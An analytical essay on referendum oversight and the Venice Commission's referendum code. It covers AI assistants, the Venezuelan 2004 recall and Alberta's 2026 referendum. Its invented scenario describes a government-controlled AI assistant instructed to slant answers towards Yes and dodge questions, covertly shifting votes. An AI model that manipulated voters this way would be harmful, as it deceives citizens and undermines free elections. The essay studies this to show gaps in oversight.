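# Independent referendum and electoral authorities as safeguards against AI manipulation

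## What referendum authorities do and why votes on power need them

In a referendum, voters answer a specific political, constitutional or legislative question themselves instead of electing people to answer it. Someone has to settle the wording, keep the list of voters, enforce the campaign rules, count the ballots and handle complaints. Most of this work usually falls to an electoral authority, a body that runs or supervises elections or referendums and is often called an electoral commission. The work is harder to do fairly when the question concerns the power of the people asking it, and harder still when those people also control the artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and news feeds, from which voters learn about the question.

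Sources and legal systems use the word "plebiscite" differently. International IDEA's *Direct Democracy*, a 2008 handbook from an intergovernmental institute in Stockholm, treats it as another word for a referendum in some countries. In Colombian law, a plebiscite asks the people to support or reject a decision that the executive has already taken, while a referendum concerns the text of a law. Bulmer (2017), in a shorter guide for constitution drafters also called *Direct Democracy*, notes that "plebiscite" often refers to votes that governments hold at their own discretion, and that it can carry a negative tone. The reference entry *Referendums and Direct Democracy* reserves the word for votes in authoritarian states.

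A "ratification vote" is a referendum that would approve, extend or enlarge the power of a particular person, government or company, called the beneficiary. The term applies under any regime, because a label that depends on one's opinion of the regime is little help in deciding what safeguards a vote needs.

Leaders have long used referendums to gain or keep power. Napoleon I held them as he rose from consul to consul for life to emperor, and Napoleon III held them again in the 1850s. Charles de Gaulle turned several French referendums into tests of confidence in himself, until he lost one in 1969 and resigned. In 1978 Augusto Pinochet, with no specific constitutional authority for a referendum, asked Chileans to endorse a text that opened with "international aggression against the government of our fatherland" and went on to confirm the legitimacy of his rule. In April 1993 Russians voted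 on whether they had confidence in Boris Yeltsin. International IDEA records all of these votes, along with others that the people who called them lost. Uruguay's military government lost a vote on its constitution in 1980, and in 2007 Venezuelans rejected, with 51 per cent against, a package that would have let the president stand for re-election indefinitely. Because leaders can lose these votes, they have a reason to tilt them, so it matters to everyone else who runs them.

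A binding referendum obliges the government to carry out the result, while a consultative one is legally only advice. The Venice Commission's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) also recognises an intermediate kind, in which the result obliges the executive to put a draft before parliament. Governments seldom want to be seen defying the voters, so they tend to follow consultative results too. An exception came in 1999, when 81.5 per cent of those voting in a New Zealand referendum wanted to cut parliament from 120 members to 99, and parliament declined to act. But making a ratification vote consultative offers little protection, because the government that must decide whether to follow a Yes is often the one that asked for it.

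The timing of a referendum depends on whether it is mandatory or optional. The law triggers mandatory referendums, for instance whenever parliament amends the constitution. Bulmer observes that governments usually hold optional ones only when it suits them.

### The jobs in any referendum

Nine jobs need doing, in roughly this order.

1. **Approve the question.** Someone checks that the wording is clear, does not push voters towards one answer and does not tie separate matters together. In 1961 French voters had to give a single answer on Algerian independence and on the president's plan for governing Algeria in the meantime.
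2. **Fix the rules.** These cover the date, the majority a proposal needs, who may vote and who may spend what.
3. **Keep the register.** The list of eligible voters has to be complete, current and open to correction.
4. **Inform voters.** In Switzerland every registered elector receives a booklet with the voting papers, and the committees behind initiatives and referendums can put their own arguments in it.
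5. **Supervise the campaign.** This means watching money, broadcasting and the use of public resources, and now AI-generated material as well.
6. **Count the votes.** Officials count the ballots, then add up the local totals.
7. **Certify the result.** Certification is the formal act by which an authority declares a result valid.
8. **Hear complaints.** A court or a higher commission decides whether something went wrong and what to do about it.
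9. **Admit observers.** Domestic and foreign observers need access well before polling day if they are to see more than the count.

One body does not have to do all of these jobs, though Lithuania's Central Electoral Commission does many of them. It checks signatures, appoints the local commissions, sets the form of the ballot paper, manages the money and publishes the result. In New Zealand, the clerk of the House of Representatives decides the wording when citizens petition for a referendum. In Chad, the Constitutional Council helps to establish the results of referendums but not of elections.

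International IDEA's *Electoral Management Design* (2014), the standard handbook on these bodies, reserves the term "electoral management body" for institutions that do at least one of five core tasks: deciding who can vote, accepting nominations, running the poll, counting the votes, and tabulating the results. This excludes courts that only hear disputes. The definition suits a handbook on administration but is too narrow for ratification votes, where a court that can annul the result may matter more than the office that prints the ballots.

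Venezuela's 2004 presidential recall vote shows how much power a single body can have when it does most of the jobs involved in running a referendum. It was not strictly a ratification vote, because the president's opponents had demanded it and it asked whether to remove him early, but it did decide whether Hugo Chávez kept power. Three of the National Electoral Council's five members identified with the governing coalition. According to the case study in International IDEA's handbook, the council rejected the first petition by three votes to two and then wrote the rules for the next one. When the new signatures came in, the majority adopted an extra test for forms that seemed to be in similar handwriting and applied it retroactively to about a million signatures. After protests and foreign pressure, it let those signatories confirm their names instead. The process took eleven months, although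 the council had scheduled it for six. The ballot paper listed "No" first, contrary to normal practice.

Chávez won by 59 per cent to 41. Observers from the Organization of American States and the Carter Center endorsed the official result, while opposition leaders alleged massive fraud. Miriam Kornblith, who wrote the case study, was a substitute member of the council at the time and is plainly a critic of its majority. Even in her account, most of the documented problems involved the rules, the register and the checking of petitions, long before anyone counted a vote.

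### Who the authorities are

International IDEA sorts electoral authorities into three models. Under the independent model, the authority stands outside the executive, manages its own budget and may answer to parliament, the courts or the head of state. India, South Africa, Canada and Poland use this model. Under the governmental model, the executive branch runs the vote through a ministry, local authorities or both, and any national election office answers to a cabinet minister. Denmark and Singapore use this model, as do Switzerland and the United States, where local authorities run the vote. France, Japan and Spain use the mixed model, in which a government department organises the vote and a separate independent body supervises it. In the 2014 survey of 217 countries and territories, 63 per cent followed the independent model, 23 per cent the governmental and 12 per cent the mixed; the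 rest held no national elections. The United Kingdom uses the governmental model for elections but not for referendums.

Formal independence has kept spreading. Joseph (2021), in *Independence in Electoral Management*, counted 17 changes of model worldwide between 2006 and 2021, and the recent ones all went towards the independent model. But Joseph distinguishes independence in law from independence in practice. An authority that relies on the executive for its budget, staff or priorities may have only the first, which leaves it open to capture, meaning it comes to serve a party it should be policing. Conversely, civil servants in a ministry can run a clean vote where there is a long habit of neutrality. An authority's formal model is therefore a weak guide to how it will behave when the government badly wants a Yes.

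Two European bodies work on these questions from outside. The Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law, advises on constitutional matters for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Commission's 61 member states include 15 from outside the Council. Its individual members act in a personal capacity, not as government delegates, according to the Venice Commission's *Mandate and Founding Documents*, and their opinions are recommendations. In October 2016 the Commission reviewed a series of troubling referendums in its member states and was concerned that most of them aimed to concentrate power and weaken parliamentary control. This concern led it to rewrite its referendum code, and it adopted the current version in June 2022.

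The other body is the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and comments on draft laws, sometimes jointly with the Venice Commission. Public Radio of Armenia's *Venice Commission publishes opinion on Armenian Draft Law on Referendum* reports one joint review, of a bill on signature collection, campaign finance and the handling of results. Neither body can order a government to change a referendum question or repeat a vote.

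The United Nations also sets a global standard. Its General Comment 25, on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, calls for an independent authority to supervise the electoral process. Joseph reads this as requiring somebody to organise the vote independently of the government, which leaves states free to choose the model.

### Three levers in the same hands

In an ordinary election, the government competes against rivals who have their own candidates to promote. A ratification vote offers a single proposal, often written by whoever would benefit from it. That beneficiary may also have up to three ways to influence the result.

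Incumbents can entrench themselves by changing the electoral rules. *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025) describes incumbents who did this and cites laws passed with minimal support in Georgia and at the last minute in Tunisia. Incumbents can also use the power to appoint the electoral authority's members. In Venezuela, appointments gave one side a three-to-two majority on the authority.

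The newest way to influence a vote is to control the AI systems through which voters get information. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI already selects the news people read and moderates their conversations online. A chatbot that answers the question "what would this proposal change?" is doing part of a referendum authority's job of informing voters, but no electoral authority has approved its answer. Whoever controls the system can decide which arguments come first, which sources it draws on and which questions it declines. Slanted answers are harder for the other side to detect than a slanted broadcast, because each person receives an answer in private and the next person may get a different one.

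A government can do the most damage when it controls the AI assistant, the referendum authority and the rules together. If it runs a biased assistant but did not appoint the authority and cannot change the rules, the authority can demand records and publish what it finds. If the government's own appointees run the authority, probably nobody will ask for the records. If the government also writes the rules, it can ensure that nobody has the right to ask. It remains an open question how far any electoral authority can protect a ratification vote when the government that would benefit controls all three.

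Asplund and colleagues found that campaigns in 2024 used AI mainly for satire, and that it disrupted elections less than people had feared. But that finding is about what campaigners made with AI, so we can infer little from it about a case in which one side controls the assistant that voters consult.

It also matters who controls the AI. A government may own a model, buy one as a public service or order a private supplier to alter one, and a government that stands to gain from a vote could plausibly do all three. But governments have a duty of neutrality, which bars public authorities from using their office or public money to favour one side of a vote. A biased public assistant breaches that duty, at least on paper.

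A company that owns a model or a platform usually controls only the AI, since it cannot appoint commissioners or amend the referendum law. But the duty of neutrality does not cover private firms, and the firm may be based in another country, beyond the authority's reach. Asplund and colleagues report that the owner of the social media platform X has sought to intervene in elections abroad. A company could also benefit directly from the result, for example in a vote on giving it a long concession to run public services. Or it could help a government win in return for favours, so that the company's control of the AI and the government's power over appointments and the law would serve the same side.

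### An invented vote

In a hypothetical country with 10 million registered voters, the government holds a referendum on extending its own term of office. Six million people vote, 3.09 million for Yes and 2.91 million for No, so Yes wins by 51.5 per cent to 48.5, a lead of 180,000 votes. Each voter who switches from Yes to No cuts that lead by two, so just over 90,000 switches, or 1.5 per cent of those who voted, would reverse the result.

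Of the six million people who voted, 2.4 million used a government-controlled AI assistant. For the assistant alone to have decided the outcome, it must have moved a net 3.75 per cent of those users, about one in 27, from No to Yes. The figure is net because some users may have noticed a slant and moved the other way. Whether an assistant can shift that many people is a question for experiments on AI persuasion.

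The assistant might also have affected the result by keeping No supporters at home, say by giving them the wrong polling date. A lost No vote changes the gap by one, while a vote switched by persuasion changes it by two, so the assistant would have had to keep about 180,000 people at home, or 4.5 per cent of the four million who did not vote. The count of 2.4 million users excludes non-voters.

The result here depends as much on the rules as on the votes. Bulmer reports that constitutional change in Denmark needs a majority of the votes cast and a Yes from at least 40 per cent of the whole electorate. In the invented country, only 30.9 per cent of registered voters voted Yes, so the Danish threshold would have denied the government its extension. But a government that writes its own rules can leave such a threshold out.

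A recount would not help the No side because it would find the same 3.09 million genuine Yes ballots. Anything the assistant did to influence those voters happened before they marked their ballots.

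## What the Venice Commission's referendum code requires

The Venice Commission rewrote its referendum code because most of the referendums that troubled it in 2016 aimed to concentrate power. It also objected to how governments called them. Many constitutions require a qualified majority in parliament, often two-thirds, to pass an amendment. A leader who lacks that majority may still have the support of half the voters, and the Commission warned against using referendums to get around the parliamentary safeguard.

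### How the code came about

The first version of the code dates from 2006 and 2007. In *Updating guidelines to ensure fair referendums in Council of Europe member States*, Gillan (2019) told the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is made up of members of national parliaments, that the code needed updating. The motion behind the report mentioned the Brexit vote, votes on immigration in Switzerland and Hungary, Ireland's vote on gay marriage, and Turkey's constitutional referendum of April 2017.

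The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe then put its requests to the Commission in Resolution 2251, *Updating guidelines to ensure fair referendums in Council of Europe member States* (2019). It wanted a rule that the executive could not call a referendum on a constitutional proposal unless parliament had backed either the proposal or the decision to hold the vote. Rule III.6 of the Commission's 2022 Revised Code requires only that parliament have the chance to give an opinion when another authority calls the vote. The opinion is not binding, and if parliament misses the deadline, the vote goes ahead without it.

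In *Promoting the revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*, Meirelles (2024) told the Assembly that the Revised Code fully incorporated the Assembly's principles. The Code does incorporate the three general principles at the head of the resolution, including the principle that executives should not use referendums to override parliament. But it omits the specific rule that would have stopped them from doing so. No numbered rule in the Code prevents a president from calling a referendum alone where the constitution allows it, although the Commission disapproves in the introduction of using referendums to circumvent parliament.

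The Assembly got more of what it wanted on supervision. The Revised Code provides for the independent body the Assembly had requested, with powers to check the question, supervise the campaign and punish breaches. The Assembly had also asked for a ban on foreign donations. The Revised Code has no such ban of its own, but it extends each country's general rules on party funding to referendum campaigns.

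The Commission adopted new guidelines in October 2020 and the final text, with an explanatory memorandum, in June 2022. According to Meirelles, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, endorsed it that September. The Council's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities endorsed it in October, in a resolution that only "encourages" local and regional authorities to take it into account.

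The code is not legally binding, so its weight depends on who uses it. Meirelles notes that the European Court of Human Rights refers to the Commission's codes in its judgments and that the codes have influenced national legislation. The *Urgent Joint Opinion on the Draft Law 3612*, on a Ukrainian referendum bill, drew on Resolution 2251's warnings about manipulated voters and executives that bypass the legislature. Opponents of a ratification vote in a Council of Europe state can therefore point to a standard that their own government's representatives helped to endorse.

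### The impartial body

The Revised Code has three parts: principles (I), conditions for applying them (II) and specific rules (III). Rule II.4.1.a requires an impartial body to organise the referendum. Unless a country has a long tradition of impartial administrators, that means independent commissions at every level down to the polling station. Under rule II.4.1.b, the central commission or another impartial authority should have six powers:

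1. to check whether a proposed question is valid and approve its final wording;
2. to give voters official information, including the legal text if they are voting on one;
3. to make public statements in real time about breaches of the rules;
4. to supervise the campaign and take "all necessary measures" to keep it proper;
5. to enforce its decisions and punish breaches;
6. to correct faulty drafting before the vote, such as a misleading question, so that nobody has to declare the whole vote invalid.

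A commission that wanted to inspect a government chatbot could argue that "all necessary measures" covers an inspection. The government's lawyers could reply that the rule mentions no power to demand software, instructions or usage records. They could also point to the word "should". The Venice Commission chooses deliberately between "should" and "must", and paragraph 23 of the memorandum describes a rule as less restrictive because it uses "should". The six powers are therefore recommended in the weaker of the two forms, and the code itself is not binding.

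Rules II.4.1.c to h cover the body's members. A country that seldom holds referendums need not keep a permanent body for them, but its law should define the membership in general terms, which makes it harder to tailor a commission to a particular vote. The central commission should include at least one judge or other independent legal expert, and may include someone from the interior ministry. All members must receive standard training. Parties, or the two sides of the question, must be able to observe the commission's work. However, a country may limit their membership to the lower, temporary commissions, so the No side might be able to observe the central commission but not sit on it.

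Whoever appoints the commission's members must not be free to dismiss them at will (II.4.1.f). This protects a commissioner who turns out to be more independent than the government expected. But no rule prevents a government from appointing the members when it stands to benefit from the referendum. It could fill every seat with allies, one of them a judge, so the limit on dismissal would not make the commission independent.

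Under rule II.4.1.h, it is "desirable" for commissions to decide by consensus or a qualified majority. This can prevent a partisan majority from abusing its power, but it can also let a minority block safeguards. If a commission of seven needs five votes to act, four government allies cannot approve a slanted question, but three can block an order to hand over a chatbot's records, and inaction helps anyone already tilting the vote. In Venezuela, the council rejected the first recall petition by three votes to two. A four-vote requirement would have stopped the majority from rejecting it, but the other two members could not have accepted it either, and the president would have stayed in office during the deadlock.

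### When new rules may apply

Under the 2007 code, which Gillan quotes, the fundamental parts of referendum law should not be open to amendment less than a year before a referendum. Rule II.3.b of the Revised Code instead provides that amendments on fundamental matters should not apply until a year after their enactment. The Venice Commission explains in paragraph 24 of the memorandum that people seldom know the date of a referendum a year in advance, though they usually do for an election.

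Suppose a parliament passes a new referendum law on 1 March and the government calls a vote for 1 October that year. Under the 2007 wording, parliament should not have changed the law so late. Under the 2022 wording, it may change the law, but the October vote should run under the old one. A vote the following April could use the new law. The revised wording is more useful in a dispute because it settles which rules govern the vote. However, the memorandum links the ban to cases of suspected manipulation, a condition missing from the rule.

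The rule covers "fundamental" matters, which II.3.d lists: who sits on the commission, who may vote, what makes a text valid, what effect the result has, and how both sides take part in public broadcasts. The list is open-ended, but it does not name campaign finance, online platforms or AI. Two months before the vote, a government could repeal a duty to disclose its chatbot's instructions and claim that this was a technical change. The Commission advises leaving at least three months between any amendment and the vote, but only in the memorandum.

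A government can also get around the rule by changing the law thirteen months before the vote, or by putting the new rules in the constitution, which II.3.b exempts. The Commission exempts constitutional rules because a majority usually needs opposition votes to amend a constitution, but a government with enough seats can amend it alone.

Rule II.3.a is meant to stop a government from writing rules for a single vote, so referendum law should have at least the rank of a statute and should not be adopted specially for one referendum. Yet in paragraph 23 the Commission finds it "conceivable" that an executive that requests a referendum could set its rules. It calls this "not entirely satisfactory", which is mild criticism given that the executive would be one side in the contest.

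### Neutrality and information

Rule I.2.2 requires equal opportunity for a proposal's supporters and opponents, so administrative authorities have to be neutral towards the campaign, the media, public funding and advertising. Rule I.3.1 extends that duty throughout the campaign period and bans authorities from campaigning with public resources. Both rules use the word "must" when they call for sanctions against breaches.

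The duty of neutrality is weaker in referendums than in elections. The Venice Commission explains in paragraphs 10 and 11 of the memorandum that the duty is absolute in elections because an authority must not use its position or public funds to stay in power. In a referendum, government bodies may argue for or against the proposal, as long as they do not abuse their position, spend public money on campaigning, or campaign in an excessive, one-sided way.

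This makes sense for a referendum on pensions or a new motorway, where voters may want to know what their government thinks, but much less sense for a vote on extending the government's own term. Such a vote decides whether the government stays in power, which is the reason for absolute neutrality in elections, yet the Commission makes no exception for it. A government could therefore claim that its AI assistant was only explaining official policy when it gave the case for Yes. The claim would be weak if the assistant pressed that case on everyone who asked a neutral question, since the public would be paying for one-sided campaigning. Somebody would still have to decide where explanation ends and campaigning begins.

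Voters should also receive balanced information, and I.3.1.e requires an impartial body to ensure they get the text of the proposal, together with either a report that presents both views or balanced material from the two sides. This information must reach voters directly and, according to the memorandum, at least two weeks before the vote. The memorandum is less clear about who should write it. Paragraph 14 gives the job to an impartial body, while paragraph 15 describes a balanced report from "the authorities" as the best solution. The Assembly had asked for an independent body "rather than the authorities".

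The main provision on online campaigning is I.3.1.g. Under it, voters should be able to identify where campaign messages come from, and internet intermediaries (companies that carry or sort other people's content, such as social networks and search engines) should give access to data on paid political advertising. The duty to give access does not cover a chatbot's answers or ranking bias, which is a tilt towards one side in what a platform's algorithm shows its users. Nobody pays for these as advertisements, so they would not appear in an advertising archive.

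The Revised Code places no duty of neutrality on companies. The closest provision is I.2.2.g, which requires campaign funding to be transparent, including contributions in kind and campaigning by third parties. A company that slanted its AI assistant towards Yes would arguably be making a large contribution in kind. The Commission does not discuss this reading, and anyone relying on it would have to prove the slant and put a monetary value on it.

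### Observers and appeals

Under Rule II.4.2, national and foreign observers should have the widest possible opportunity to observe a referendum. Their work must cover the referendum question and the campaign as well as polling day, and they should also assess whether the authorities have stayed neutral. They should be able to go everywhere that "operations connected with the referendum" take place, and the law should state any exceptions and the reasons for them. The Venice Commission evidently had counting halls and offices in mind. Even if the rule covers data centres, an observer walking around one would learn nothing about the instructions a chatbot was following.

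Under II.4.3, the appeal body must be able to deal with the voters' register, campaign finance, free suffrage and the result, among other things. All voters must have the right to appeal, although a country may require a reasonable number of them to join an appeal against the result. Deadlines must be short. The body must be able to cancel the vote if irregularities "may have affected the outcome", and cancelling the overall result requires a new vote.

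The appeal body need not be a court. The Commission used to recommend a final appeal to a court, but it dropped that recommendation in the revision and noted only that most member states prefer such an appeal. The Revised Code does require the body to be impartial, independent and bound by law, with the powers to examine a case and provide an effective remedy. A determined appeal body could read this as permission to demand a chatbot's records, though short deadlines would leave it little time to study them.

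### What the 2024 Declaration adds

The Revised Code does not mention artificial intelligence (AI). The Venice Commission's later *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024), or 2024 Declaration, is about AI, but it interprets the Commission's 2002 code on elections and has no formal bearing on the referendum code.

There is still a reasonable case for applying the Declaration to referendums, because both codes rest on free and equal suffrage and the Commission wrote in the 2022 memorandum that its referendum guidelines echo the elections code as far as possible. But much of the Declaration concerns parties and candidates, and a government could fairly object that the Commission could have interpreted both codes but interpreted only the one on elections. The Commission later relied on the Declaration in its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election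 results by Constitutional Courts*, which also concerned elections.

Paragraph 8 deals with deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something. States should prohibit and punish political deepfakes, which the Venice Commission defines as deceptive AI-generated content distributed to influence an election or to infringe "voters' freedom to make informed decisions". The second half of that definition would fit a referendum as written. Voters should also know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

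Under paragraph 9, equality of opportunity also applies online. A footnote to the explanatory report counts chatbots and other generative AI as internet intermediaries, which brings them under paragraph 45, where the Commission asks for regulations to ensure that intermediaries' algorithms do not favour certain parties or candidates. To that end, it wants independent and continuing audits of the AI algorithms used in electoral campaigns. Nothing else in either text addresses a biased AI assistant as directly. However, the request for audits is in the explanatory report, while the Declaration itself contains only a general principle of fairness in how content spreads.

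An independent body with adequate resources and the power to act quickly should enforce these rules. Paragraph 54 suggests that an impartial electoral authority should be able to order companies to remove clearly defined content. A captured authority could use that power to silence the No campaign. The Commission warns against undue state intervention, rules out banning a site merely for criticising the government, and notes that AI could be used to police opposition parties while sparing those in government. It therefore requires impartiality and a right of appeal, but these requirements protect the No side only if the authority and the appeal body are impartial in practice.

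The most detailed provisions, in paragraphs 27 and 71, concern technology that electoral authorities use themselves. The authorities should disclose their algorithms and AI systems, and independent auditors should examine the technology and publish their findings. People should be able to challenge the choice of a tool and decisions based on it. Legislation should set clear rules on observers' access to digital systems, and observer missions should consider including specialists. Security or personal data may justify limits on access, but if the public cannot see how a system works, independent auditors should still examine it and publish their conclusions.

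These provisions cover the electoral authority's own technology, so they do not give observers access to a chatbot that belongs to a ministry or a company. The strictest rules would apply if the authority ran the chatbot itself. The Commission suggests using AI to answer citizens' questions about electoral rules and how to vote.

### The invented vote under both texts

In the invented country, Yes won narrowly after many voters had used a government-controlled assistant. Suppose the government had studied the Revised Code beforehand. Two years before the vote, it filled all seven seats on the electoral commission with allies, including a retired judge. It consulted the public and passed a new referendum law thirteen months before the vote. It posted every voter a fair booklet and bought no online advertising. Then it instructed the assistant to put the arguments for Yes first and to avoid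 questions about how long the extension would last.

The instruction to the assistant is the clearest breach. It violates the duty of neutrality and probably the ban on campaigning with public resources. The commission could investigate, but its members owe their seats to the government. Any voter could appeal, but no voter has a right to see the instructions that contain the evidence. Observers, like any member of the public, could question the assistant and report a pattern in its answers, but they would not learn whether the government had ordered it. The advertising data would contain no evidence because the government bought no advertisements.

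If the 2024 Declaration applied, an independent audit might find the instruction. But audits depend on a law, and the government that would have to propose it has a reason to conceal the instruction. If a private company had slanted the assistant on its own initiative, there would be no neutrality breach, and only the argument about contributions in kind would remain.

The rules on majorities would not have prevented the No side's defeat either. A Danish-style rule requiring Yes votes from a minimum share of the whole electorate would have defeated the extension, but the Venice Commission generally advises against such thresholds. Rule III.7.b allows them on matters of fundamental constitutional significance, but does not require them.

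| Problem | Revised Code | 2024 Declaration (elections only) | Gap in a ratification vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government slants its own assistant | Authorities must stay neutral (I.2.2, I.3.1), but may argue for their view (memorandum, 11) | Independent audits of AI algorithms in campaigns (45) | No express right to see the assistant's instructions or records |
| A company slants its assistant | No duty of neutrality; contributions in kind must be transparent (I.2.2.g) | Chatbots count as intermediaries, which states should regulate (footnote 24; 45) | The state that should regulate the company may be the beneficiary |
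| A feed has a ranking bias | Data on paid political advertising only (I.3.1.g) | Algorithms should not favour parties or candidates (45) | Nothing on unpaid ranking for Yes or No |
| Somebody spreads a deepfake | No specific rule | States should prohibit and punish it (8) | The ban reaches referendums only by analogy |
| The beneficiary picks the commissioners | No dismissal at will (II.4.1.f) | States should reinforce independence (27.a) | Nothing bars the beneficiary from appointing all of them |
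| The beneficiary rewrites the rules | A statute, and a year's delay for fundamental matters (II.3.a, b) | Wide consultation before authorities adopt new technology (23) | Early planning, constitutional amendment, or an executive that sets its own rules (memorandum, 23) |
| Observers want to inspect an AI system | Access to places, and a brief to assess neutrality (II.4.2) | Legal rules on access to electoral authorities' systems (71.b) | No access to a ministry's or company's assistant |
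| Voters challenge the result | Annulment if irregularities may have affected the outcome (II.4.3.e) | Challenges to electoral authorities' AI tools and decisions (27.d) | Voters need evidence that the beneficiary holds |

### Texts from 2025 and 2026

The gap on companies has narrowed a little since 2024. In its report on election campaigns, *Freedom of Expression, Prohibition of Hate Speech and Promotion of Pluralism* (2026), the Venice Commission observes that power over political communication has passed from newspaper and broadcasting editors to a few private global companies, and that opaque algorithms make it hard for supervisors and observers to understand why voters see what they see. It recommends public regulation of these companies and quotes its Updated Rule of Law Checklist, according to which large platforms' decisions can affect citizens much as public authorities' decisions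 do. Platforms with that much influence should have to assess and reduce risks to human rights and to participation in public debate, under independent regulators and with review by the courts.

That is still weaker than a duty of neutrality, and still a recommendation. The European Union does have binding law. The Venice Commission notes that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to mitigate "systemic risks" to civic discourse and elections. A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025, but its labels and notices cover advertisements, so it adds nothing to the Revised Code on unpaid rankings and chatbot answers.

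No text from these two years appears to extend the 2024 Declaration to referendums. In March 2026, the Commission listed three documents on AI and elections, from 2019, 2020 and 2024. *Restaurar el Estado de derecho y preservar el pluralismo*, a Spanish Commission member's account for CEPC, a state research centre in Madrid, covers the sessions of June and October 2026. The general reports it mentions deal with voting from abroad and the liability of ministers.

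Any future extension may also carry less weight with AI companies. The United States, where several of the largest AI companies are based, will leave the Commission at the end of 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Così la Commissione di Venezia ripara lo Stato di diritto* (2026).

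## Who writes the question and the rules

Under the Revised Code, an impartial commission should approve the final wording of a referendum question. On 19 October 2026, the Canadian province of Alberta voted on ten questions that its own cabinet had set. Several would have given the provincial government more power over immigration, the choice of judges and conflicts between provincial and federal law, so they count as ratification votes. Canada is not in the Council of Europe, so the Code is only a standard for comparison there, but Alberta is a useful case because most of the argument was about the questions and the rules. After the result, a separatist leader complained about postal voting but did not allege fraud.

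### Ten questions from one cabinet

Alberta Premier Danielle Smith announced nine referendum questions in February 2026, and cabinet fixed their wording by order on 31 March. The tenth, on separation from Canada, followed on 21 May. One order also made the results of its questions non-binding, according to Elections Alberta, the electoral authority that ran the vote. Wesley (2026) argues in *Ten Questions, One Real Decision* that such a vote does not simply let the people decide, since the premier chose what to ask them and how to frame it.

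Campaigners had already proposed their own wordings. Opponents of separation gathered 404,293 verified signatures on a petition for the question "Do you agree that Alberta should remain in Canada?" Organisers of a separatist petition claimed more than 301,000 signatures for a question on whether Alberta "shall become a sovereign country". Each side worded its question so that Yes was the answer it wanted. Cabinet used neither wording and wrote a third.

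### What was wrong with Question 1

Question 1 asked whether voters supported the government taking more control over immigration. It then gave three purposes: "decreasing immigration to more sustainable levels", prioritising economic migration, and "giving Albertans first priority on new employment opportunities".

The Revised Code bars questions that suggest an answer, as this one does. The phrase "more sustainable" implies that present levels are too high, which a No voter might dispute. The stated purposes are all benefits, and the question mentions no drawbacks. A plainer version would be "Should the Government of Alberta have more control over immigration to the province?"

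The question also combines separate matters, as the French question on Algeria did in 1961. Someone who wants Alberta to choose more of its own immigrants, but does not want fewer immigrants, cannot answer accurately. These aims may also conflict. CBA Alberta (2026), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, explains that the federal government sets a yearly limit on how many economic immigrants Alberta may nominate for permanent residence, which was 6,403 for 2026. A higher limit would give the province more control and let it nominate more people, but the question refers to decreasing immigration.

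The Muttart Foundation says Question 1 could give voters a false picture of how immigration worked at the time, because policy changes had already dealt with much of what the question proposed.

A Yes to three purposes at once also lets the government decide, after the vote, which of them the voters endorsed. It can cite the same vote to justify nominating more immigrants or cutting services to discourage them.

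Other questions had similar faults. Question 4 proposed charging some immigrants "a reasonable fee or premium" for health care and education, which presumes the fee would be fair. Question 7 concerned the "unelected federal Senate", and Question 8 was about federal programmes that "intrude on provincial jurisdiction". Four days before the vote, CBA National's *A ballot of word salads* (2026) reported that legal scholars found the questions hard to parse.

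Four of the questions proposed working with other willing provinces to amend the Canadian Constitution, which the government could not do alone. BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026) quotes the lawyer Robert Hawkes as saying that an amendment needs at least seven provinces with half the population, and that abolishing the Senate needs all ten. Hawkes thought the ballot had raised expectations about what was only the first step of a long process.

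### How an authority can test a question

A commission that has to approve a question can test it on voters first. It might begin with individual interviews, in which people read the question and explain in their own words what would happen after a Yes or a No vote. For Question 1, the interviewer would learn whether people took Yes to mean fewer immigrants or the same number under provincial control. Group discussions are better for finding words that one side considers unfair, because supporters and opponents hear each other's objections.

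Neither method measures how many votes a wording would change. To measure this, the commission needs a survey that gives different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. Because the groups are random, a difference in their answers too large to be sampling error must come from the wording.

A poll on Alberta's tenth question gives a rough idea of how large such effects could be. Voters had to choose between remaining a province of Canada and having the government begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. The Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) reported that 60 per cent would vote against starting the process and 35 per cent for it. Half of respondents called the question confusing. The pollsters also asked more simply whether Alberta should leave Canada or stay. MaplePolls' *Alberta independence referendum polls* (2026) lists the result as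 67 per cent for staying and 30 per cent for leaving, with a sample of 800. The lead for staying was 25 points on the official question and 37 on the simpler one.

Some of that 12-point gap reflects a real difference between the questions. A person can want Alberta to stay in Canada and also want a binding vote to settle the argument, so Wesley describes the two official options as far from mutually exclusive. Even so, a gap only a quarter as large would equal the government's lead in the invented country, where Yes won by three points.

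A 2018 draft report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe argued that Yes/No questions are not always the clearest. It proposed requiring a second vote when the first cannot offer voters the final options. Alberta's tenth question provided for a second vote, but voters did not find the choice easy to follow.

Testing the question protects voters only if somebody has to act on the results. The government may keep its wording and accept some bad publicity if the commission can only advise. Letting the commission make the final decision gives the government a reason to submit a fair question in the first place.

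### Did the wording work?

The government campaigned for Yes on the first nine questions, while Smith also argued for staying in Canada. *Alberta referendum costs climbing with another $365K in promotion, says Nenshi* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported about 365,000 Canadian dollars in contract fees for a televised address and promotional videos, a figure that opposition leader Naheed Nenshi obtained through a freedom of information request. *Grading the Government's Referendum Website & Brochure* (Hill, 2026), a teacher's assessment, found that the government's referendum website explained why Yes was right instead of what each answer would do. The Revised Code bars campaigning with public money.

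Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also opposed the proposals, urging Albertans to vote No on all nine questions. A national government in a similar position would have no higher government to oppose it.

Voters approved the five questions on immigration and voter identification and rejected the four on the Constitution. On the tenth question, 1,556,316 people (74.9 per cent) chose to remain in Canada and 520,233 chose to start the separation process (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026, *Alberta referendum official results*). The table compares the first nine results with an August poll by Research Co., in which Yes and No do not add up to 100 because the figures include undecided respondents.

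| Question | Wording that favours Yes | August poll, Yes–No (%) | Yes, share of valid votes (%) | Yes, share of registered voters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
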